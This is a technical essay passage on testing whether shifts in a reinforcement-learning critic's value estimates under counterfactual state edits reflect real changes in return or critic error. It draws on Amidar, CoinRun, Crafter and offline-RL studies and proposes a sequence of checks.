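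RACCER-Rewind, a version that Gajcin and colleagues included in their bike-sharing comparison, goes back several steps and tries different actions. If the new sequence is as long as the original, the original and counterfactual states occur at the same point in time. The difference between their value estimates then reflects the agent's different actions and any random events, instead of the passage of time. Rerunning the original actions several times would show how much random events contribute.

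### The dispute over unreachable states

The case for strict plausibility is that an unconstrained search tends to find extrapolation errors, and may then report a dependence that never affects the agent during play. In the RACCER study, Gajcin and Dusparic add that people lose time and trust when they receive advice they can't follow. This matters for a loan applicant but less for a researcher examining a critic, since the researcher doesn't intend to bring about the edited state.

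Unreachable states can be useful because ordinary play may never separate two possible causes. Suppose that in every recorded state a door is open exactly when a light is green, and that a critic estimates value as V̂ = a·door + b·light, where door is 1 if open and light is 1 if green, and each is otherwise 0. The pairs (a, b) = (0.6, 0), (0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.6) give identical estimates for every recorded state, and changing both features together always shifts the estimate by 0.6. Closing the door while the light stays green lowers the estimate by 0.6, 0.3 or 0, respectively, so this edit distinguishes the three critics. A constraint that allows only likely states would exclude it.

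Weltevrede and colleagues built an example of this kind for policies. An agent must reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. Each of the four training tasks starts the agent at the end of a different arm and has a different background colour. On the shortest routes, the colour perfectly predicts the right action. Extra moves connect the ends of the arms, so across all reachable states every colour occurs in every arm and no longer predicts the right action.

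They tested the agents on a new background colour, which is unreachable because no action changes the background. Over 100 training runs with different random seeds, a standard PPO agent failed to generalise to the new colour. An agent generalised to it when it explored at the start of each episode and so trained on all the reachable states. The experiment measured the agents' performance, not their value estimates, but a critic trained on the same narrow routes could rely on colour in the same way, and edits confined to those routes would not reveal this.

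The training data never determined how the critic should divide 0.6 between the door and the light, so the division is an accident of training, which defenders of strict plausibility can cite in reply. But the division is still a fact about the trained critic, and it matters as soon as the agent enters an environment where the door and the light vary separately. A bad estimate in an unreachable state does not show that the critic is wrong in ordinary play, so researchers should report results from unreachable states separately from results in ordinary play.

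A test of a critic's accuracy needs legal states, because an illegal state may have no true value to compare with the estimate. Among legal states, the right constraint depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know what changes the estimate during normal play should stay close to recorded states. Finding out which of two linked features the critic uses requires separating them, even if no policy could reach the resulting state. The inventory swaps in Crafter deliberately separated linked features in this way.

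## Telling a real change in value from a critic's error

An edited state can meet every plausibility constraint and still shift the value estimate because of an error in the critic. To check for this, a researcher has to compare the shift with the change in the reward the agent actually collects.

### Splitting a value shift into two parts

Let e(s) = V̂(s) − v_π(s) be the critic's error for state s. For any original state s and edited state s',

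V̂(s') − V̂(s) = [v_π(s') − v_π(s)] + [e(s') − e(s)].

The first bracket is the real change in the agent's expected return, and the second is the change in the critic's error. The equation follows from the definition of e, so it holds for every critic. The critic network gives the left side exactly, and rollouts give an estimate of the first bracket. Subtracting that estimate from the left side gives an estimate of the change in error.

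Suppose an edit lowers a critic's estimate from 0.70 to 0.20, while the agent's average return falls only from 0.68 to 0.64:

| | Original state | Edited state | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Average return | 0.68 | 0.64 | −0.04 |
| Critic's error | +0.02 | −0.44 | −0.46 |

Only −0.04 of the shift is real, and the other −0.46 is error.

The average returns are uncertain too. If single returns have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the researcher runs 400 rollouts per state, each average has a standard error of 0.5/√400 = 0.025. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of √2 × 0.025, or about 0.035. The 95% interval for the real change therefore runs from about −0.11 to +0.03, so the edit may have had no effect on the real value. The error term has the same standard error, but at −0.46 it is 13 standard errors from zero.

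About 2,500 rollouts per state would reduce the standard error to 0.014, which is usually enough to tell a change of −0.04 from zero. Giving both states the same random events, for example by using the same random seeds, can require fewer rollouts. If this makes the paired returns correlate at 0.8, 400 pairs give a standard error of 0.016. The gain disappears if the edit soon makes the two runs diverge.

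A large error term doesn't show which of the two states the critic misjudged. If the average returns had been 0.22 and 0.18, the real change would again be −0.04 and the error term −0.46. But the critic would be nearly right about the edited state, and the edit would have exposed an error of 0.48 in its estimate for the recorded state. A researcher should therefore report both errors as well as their difference. A critic that overestimates both states by 0.3 has an error term of zero, so a constant bias has no effect on the shift.

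The two terms can also cancel. If an edit lowers the true value by 0.5 and the estimate doesn't change, the error has risen by 0.5. A search for edits that change the estimate will never return such an edit, so it can't find features the critic should respond to but doesn't.

### Why critics err away from their data

Much of the evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, list three causes of extrapolation error. The recordings may contain nothing similar to the situation the critic is evaluating. They may misrepresent how likely an outcome is, because one that is rare in the environment happened to occur often in the sample. Or the training loss may give most weight to situations that are common in the recordings but rare under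 the policy the critic is meant to evaluate.

Their clearest experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same recordings, but only one had chosen the recorded actions. That agent's value estimates stayed stable. The other agent performed much worse in every trial, and its estimates were unstable or diverged. Since the data were identical, the second agent must have done worse because its policy tended to select actions the recordings didn't cover.

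An agent that acts for itself can correct such errors. If it overestimates an unfamiliar action, it tries the action, gets less reward than expected and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues studied unfamiliar actions, not edited states, but the same reasoning applies to an edited state that is unreachable. No agent can visit that state during training, so nothing corrects the critic's estimate for it.

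A critic can fit its training states perfectly and still make these errors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted polynomials to exact values at a few sampled states. A polynomial of degree 6 missed some of the samples, while one of degree 9 passed through all of them but had larger errors in between. A critic with millions of weights could be accurate on every recorded state and wrong about a state that differs from one of them by a single edit.

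Training targets add further errors, because many critics learn from their own estimates. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show how these errors add up in an environment without randomness or discounting. Let b_t be the gap between the critic's value at step t and its one-step target, which is the next reward plus the critic's value for the next state. If the value at the end of the run is exact, the error at the start is

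e₀ = b₀ + b₁ + … + b_{H−1},

where H is the number of steps. Take a gap of 0.01 at each of 100 steps. If all the gaps have the same sign, the value error is 1.0. If their signs are random and independent, it is typically about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. The training loss is the mean squared gap, 0.0001, in both cases, so a tiny loss is compatible with a large value error. Discounting limits the build-up to roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

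In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured this build-up in a task with known values, a combination lock with up to 4,096 states. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. A DQN with one-step targets had large value errors, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer than that of a DQN with 64-step targets. In harder robot tasks, networks up to 35 times larger improved results somewhat but did not solve the problem.

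Q-learning has another source of error because its target uses the highest estimated action value in the next state. Suppose five actions are equally good, and the critic's errors are independent and uniform between −0.3 and +0.3. The errors average zero, but the highest of the five estimates is too high by 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.2 on average. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that when actions are equally good, any errors that average zero but are not all zero make the highest estimate too high. In six Atari games, they found that DQN's estimates were consistently higher than the discounted rewards it went on to collect. A PPO critic takes no maximum, so it doesn't have this bias.

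A search for the counterfactual state that most changes a critic's estimate also selects for large errors, whatever kind of critic it uses. Suppose a program tries 1,000 edits that leave the true value unchanged, and the critic's errors for them are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate will be about 0.32 below the true value on average, although a typical estimate is off by less than 0.1.

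A critic can misjudge an unfamiliar state without its value estimate shifting. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) studied new combinations of familiar objects, such as a tree and a pedestrian that a car has to avoid at the same time after meeting each separately in training. They trained a critic offline with an algorithm called CQL and compared its estimates with the returns a car obtained at a simulated roundabout. The critic gave the new combinations about the same values as familiar states, which they interpreted as a sign of memorisation. Crossed edits, like those of the diamond and the pickaxe in Crafter, can easily create such combinations, so a missing shift may mean that the critic has not learned what the new combination implies.

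The training method can also affect whether a critic's estimate is too high or too low. Some offline methods use "pessimism", which deliberately lowers the critic's values for unfamiliar actions (*SMAC*, 2026). If an edit makes the agent's usual action unfamiliar in its new surroundings, such a critic may return a lower value for that reason alone.

A critic's accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to its accuracy on edited states. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared two designs for critics that rate a language model's work on math problems. One design's squared error was modestly lower than the other's on the kind of problems used in training, and less than half the other's on a harder set.

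### The Amidar experiments

Witty and colleagues made an early attempt to measure a critic's error on edited states of the game Amidar. The player moves around a grid of 88 line segments and earns reward the first time they cross each one. Five enemies patrol the grid, and touching one ends the game. The researchers' version, Intervenidar, let them change the segments, the enemies and the player's position before play began.

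The agent was a DQN with several later improvements, including one designed to reduce overestimation. It always trained from the same starting position, in a game without randomness. The researchers then made five kinds of edit, all of which produced unreachable states. To check whether the edited games were still playable, they trained new agents on each kind:

| Edit before the game begins | Reward of agents trained on the edited games, as a share of the baseline |
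|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment | 94% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill in one to four separate line segments | 77% |
| Start the player in a random location | 90% |

For four of the edits, the new agents earned most of the baseline reward, so the games hadn't become hopeless. The 14% result is odd because fewer enemies should make the game easier, so training probably failed in that case.

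The researchers produced off-policy states in three ways. They had the agent take over games from human players, take over games from other trained agents, or take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of its own game. For each state, they recorded the critic's estimate and the reward the agent went on to collect.

In ordinary games, the value estimate errors were small and spread evenly around zero, but in off-policy and unreachable states the network always overestimated. The agent did worst when segments were already filled in or it started from a random location. It often stood still until an enemy ended the game, sometimes without crossing any segments. In one example, filling in one segment cut the reward by about 90%, even though it left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level.

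The edits may have caused these overestimates without raising the value estimate. If the estimate stays at 5 while the average return drops from 5 to 1, the critic's error grows from 0 to 4, but the value shift is zero. The published averages are not enough to tell whether the estimate rose, the return fell, or both.

Witty and colleagues also found that the error was largest where the reward was lowest, and concluded that choosing good actions is related to estimating values correctly. Part of this relationship follows from defining the error as V̂ minus the return, since even a critic that gave every state the same value would have its largest errors where the return was lowest. The researchers also divided each error by the reward in the same condition before plotting it, which makes errors look larger when rewards are low. Their results are good evidence of overestimation, but weaker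 evidence that the two abilities are linked.

To see whether the network represented the edited states differently from training states, the researchers measured the distance between its last-layer activations for the two. Performance was worst where this distance was greatest, as with filled segments and random starts.

Varied experience helped more than any change to the network. An agent that began every training game with 50 random actions earned almost twice the baseline agent's reward from human starts and in all the unreachable conditions. Smaller fully connected layers also helped. Performance on edited games fell slightly when training continued until the reward stopped rising. These gains are in reward, so they don't show whether the value estimates became more accurate.

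The experiments covered one game and one family of algorithms, but later results are consistent with them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) edited the memory of the original Atari games to create more than 200 variations, most of them meant to be easier. People practised 15 of the games and then played one variation of each, and their scores rose in 13. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the deep learning agents, lost more than half its performance in 10. In one variation of Pong, the opponent stops moving while the ball approaches the agent, which lowers the scores of agents that predict the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

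Later evidence also supports the benefit of varied starts. Weltevrede and colleagues added an exploration phase to the start of each episode, and this also improved performance on unfamiliar levels in Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. Neither of these studies measured value estimates, and no later work appears to have repeated the Amidar comparison of estimates and returns across many games.

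### An actor and a critic that generalise differently

Edits can also show that an agent's policy and its critic have learned different things. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

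They then compared the critic's value estimates, rather than the agent's actions, on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. A map of the estimate's gradient highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin.

We can tell from the rules that this is an error, without running any rollouts. If a level contains no coin, no policy can earn anything, so v_π and v* are both zero. A critic that gives a high value to a coinless image at the end wall would be off by its entire estimate. A search for value shifts would miss this error, because removing the coin barely changes the critic's estimate.

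To compare the critic with the policy (the "actor"), the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that sought the highest estimate would have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. It seems to have learned to move right, while its critic had learned to value the area beside the wall highly.

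Both rules worked equally well in training, so the actor and the critic didn't have to learn the same one. PPO uses the critic to improve the policy during training, but the trained policy acts without it. The test's one weakness is that the critic wasn't trained on the area beyond the wall, so its lower estimates there could be ordinary extrapolation errors. The comparison with and without the coin doesn't have this problem, since the critic's training included both the wall and the coin.

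The actor ran past the coin far less often when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Langosco and colleagues did not report whether the critic improved similarly.

### When the agent plays a better position worse

Filling in a segment in Amidar is the hardest case. The best possible player loses at most a little reward and has less of the level left to complete, so the optimal value v* hardly changes. But the trained agent stops playing properly, so the true value under its policy, v_π, falls sharply.

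The diving game can make this precise. In the original state, v_π is 0.486 and v* is 0.729. Suppose a researcher removes the shark. The best policy now always reaches the boat on the third stroke, which raises v* to 0.81. But this agent learned to steer by the shark, and without it the agent swims off course, so v_π falls to 0.10. Two critics that both returned 0.50 before the edit now respond differently:

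| Critic | New estimate | Error against v_π | Error against v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.50 | −0.21 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | −0.71 |

Critic A's estimate rises because the position is better, while critic B's falls because the play is worse. By the usual standard for an actor-critic agent, B is right and A has made a serious error. It is less clear which is right for a Q-learning agent, which aims at optimal values, but researchers still judge estimates against the agent's own returns. For example, *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) defines overestimation as an estimate above what the agent's current policy would earn.

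A second equation separates the critic's error from the policy's shortfall:

V̂ − v_π = (V̂ − v*) + (v* − v_π)

For critic A, this gives 0.50 = −0.21 + 0.71. The critic appears to overestimate only because the agent plays so far below its potential. This could at least partly explain the overestimates in Amidar too.

The three values together are more informative than any two of them:

| Value estimate | Agent's average return | Optimal value | Most likely explanation |
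|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The edit made the position worse |
| Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | The shift is an error |
| Falls | Falls | Unchanged or rises | The agent plays badly, and the estimate reflects it |
| Rises | Falls | Rises | The estimate follows the position, not the agent's play |
| Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged or rises | The agent plays badly, and the estimate does not reflect it |
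| Unchanged | Falls | Falls | The critic does not respond to something important |

A collapse in play is not evidence of a bad critic. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that offline agents' performance often depends less on how well they learn values than on how researchers derive a policy from those values and how well that policy handles new situations.

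In practice, v* is rarely known. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks have no formula for it, and that any substitute adds its own error, which grows with the length of the task. A stronger agent's return gives only a lower bound. If an agent trained on the edited state gets a return of 0.7, v* is at least about 0.7, but if it gets 0.1, the training may have failed, as it probably did in Amidar without some of the enemies.

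Better training can reduce regret, the gap between v* and v_π. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared agents trained on randomly varied grid worlds with agents trained on levels chosen for high regret. The second group was less likely to pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar levels, although the method did not always find policies with the lowest possible worst-case regret. When regret is smaller, it matters less which of the two values a researcher uses as the standard.

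### A sequence of tests

No single test separates real changes from errors in every case, but several easy ones can rule out most mistakes. A good first test is whether the edited state is legal. A program can check the state against the rules and confirm that the simulator will start from it. This test fails when the program omits a rule, and it can't be used on generated frames, which have no underlying game state.

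The next step is to run rollouts, which measure v_π directly. They must use the same rewards, discount factor and level of randomness in the agent's actions as the critic's training. The Amidar agent, for example, received a reward of 1 for any increase in score, so the researcher should calculate returns from those rewards rather than the on-screen score. They also have to set variables that the critic can't see, such as Crafter's record of completed achievements.

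Rare disasters can make rollouts misleading. If one run in 1,000 ends with a penalty of 100, the penalty lowers the true value by 0.1. But there is a 67% chance that 400 rollouts will include no such run, in which case the estimate will miss the penalty and the measured spread will be too small. Rollouts also don't show whether a low return comes from the position or from the agent's play.

To answer that question, the researcher needs an estimate of v*. In board games, a deeper search can provide one, though it may share errors with the network that guides it. For chess positions with up to seven pieces, databases called tablebases give the exact result of best play. This result is v*, which can differ from what a value network should predict. Take an endgame that is a draw with best play but hard to defend. If the stronger side wins 60% of the engine's games against itself from there and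 draws the rest, its v_π is 0.8, counting a draw as half a point, while its v* is 0.5. Most video games and robot simulators have neither tablebases nor a strong search program, so a researcher has to train a stronger agent and accept a lower bound on v*.

Another check is to train several new critics on recordings of the same fixed policy and compare their estimates for the same pair of states. If the original critic's estimate falls by 0.50 and the estimates of four new critics fall by 0.02 to 0.08, the large drop is probably an error specific to the original network. The policy should stay fixed because, if the researcher retrained the whole agent, each critic would estimate the value of a different policy, and the critics could disagree without any of them being wrong.

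The critics must also be independent. Double DQN evaluates its targets with an older copy of the same network, and Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the two remain correlated, so overestimation persists. Their method trains two sets of action values, each of which evaluates the other's choices. It reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games. But the two sets share most of the network and learn from the same stored experience, so they would not give independent estimates of an edit's effect on value.

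Separate networks can still make the same mistake if their training data have the same gap. In CoinRun, agents learned to ignore the coin with every random seed, because the coin was always in the same place. New critics trained on those levels might all give high values to the end wall.

The distance from a counterfactual state to the training states helps a researcher decide how much to trust the estimate. It can be measured in the network's last-layer activations, as in Amidar. A large distance suggests extrapolation error, though the estimate may still be right. A small distance is even less conclusive. If a critic has learned to ignore coins, its activations may be almost the same with and without one, and the distance will be close to zero just where the error is largest. Measuring distance in another network's activations, or between the simulator's stored variables, avoids this problem.

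The last test uses control edits, which change something unimportant, like the placebo edit suggested for Crafter. They should be the same size as the edit under test, such as the same number of tiles or the same distance between latent codes. In Space Invaders, one variation by Blüml and colleagues would work as a control edit. It moves the protective shields one or three pixels to the right, which people often don't notice and which hardly affects the difficulty.

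When a search has chosen the edit, the fair comparison is with the largest shift among the same number of control edits, not the average shift. In the earlier example, the largest fall among 1,000 harmless edits was about 0.32, so a fall of 0.30 found by searching 1,000 candidates would be weak evidence of a real change in value. Control edits fail when the researcher is wrong about what is harmless. In Go, a stone in a distant corner can decide a capture across the board, so the researcher may need rollouts or an examiner to check the controls too.
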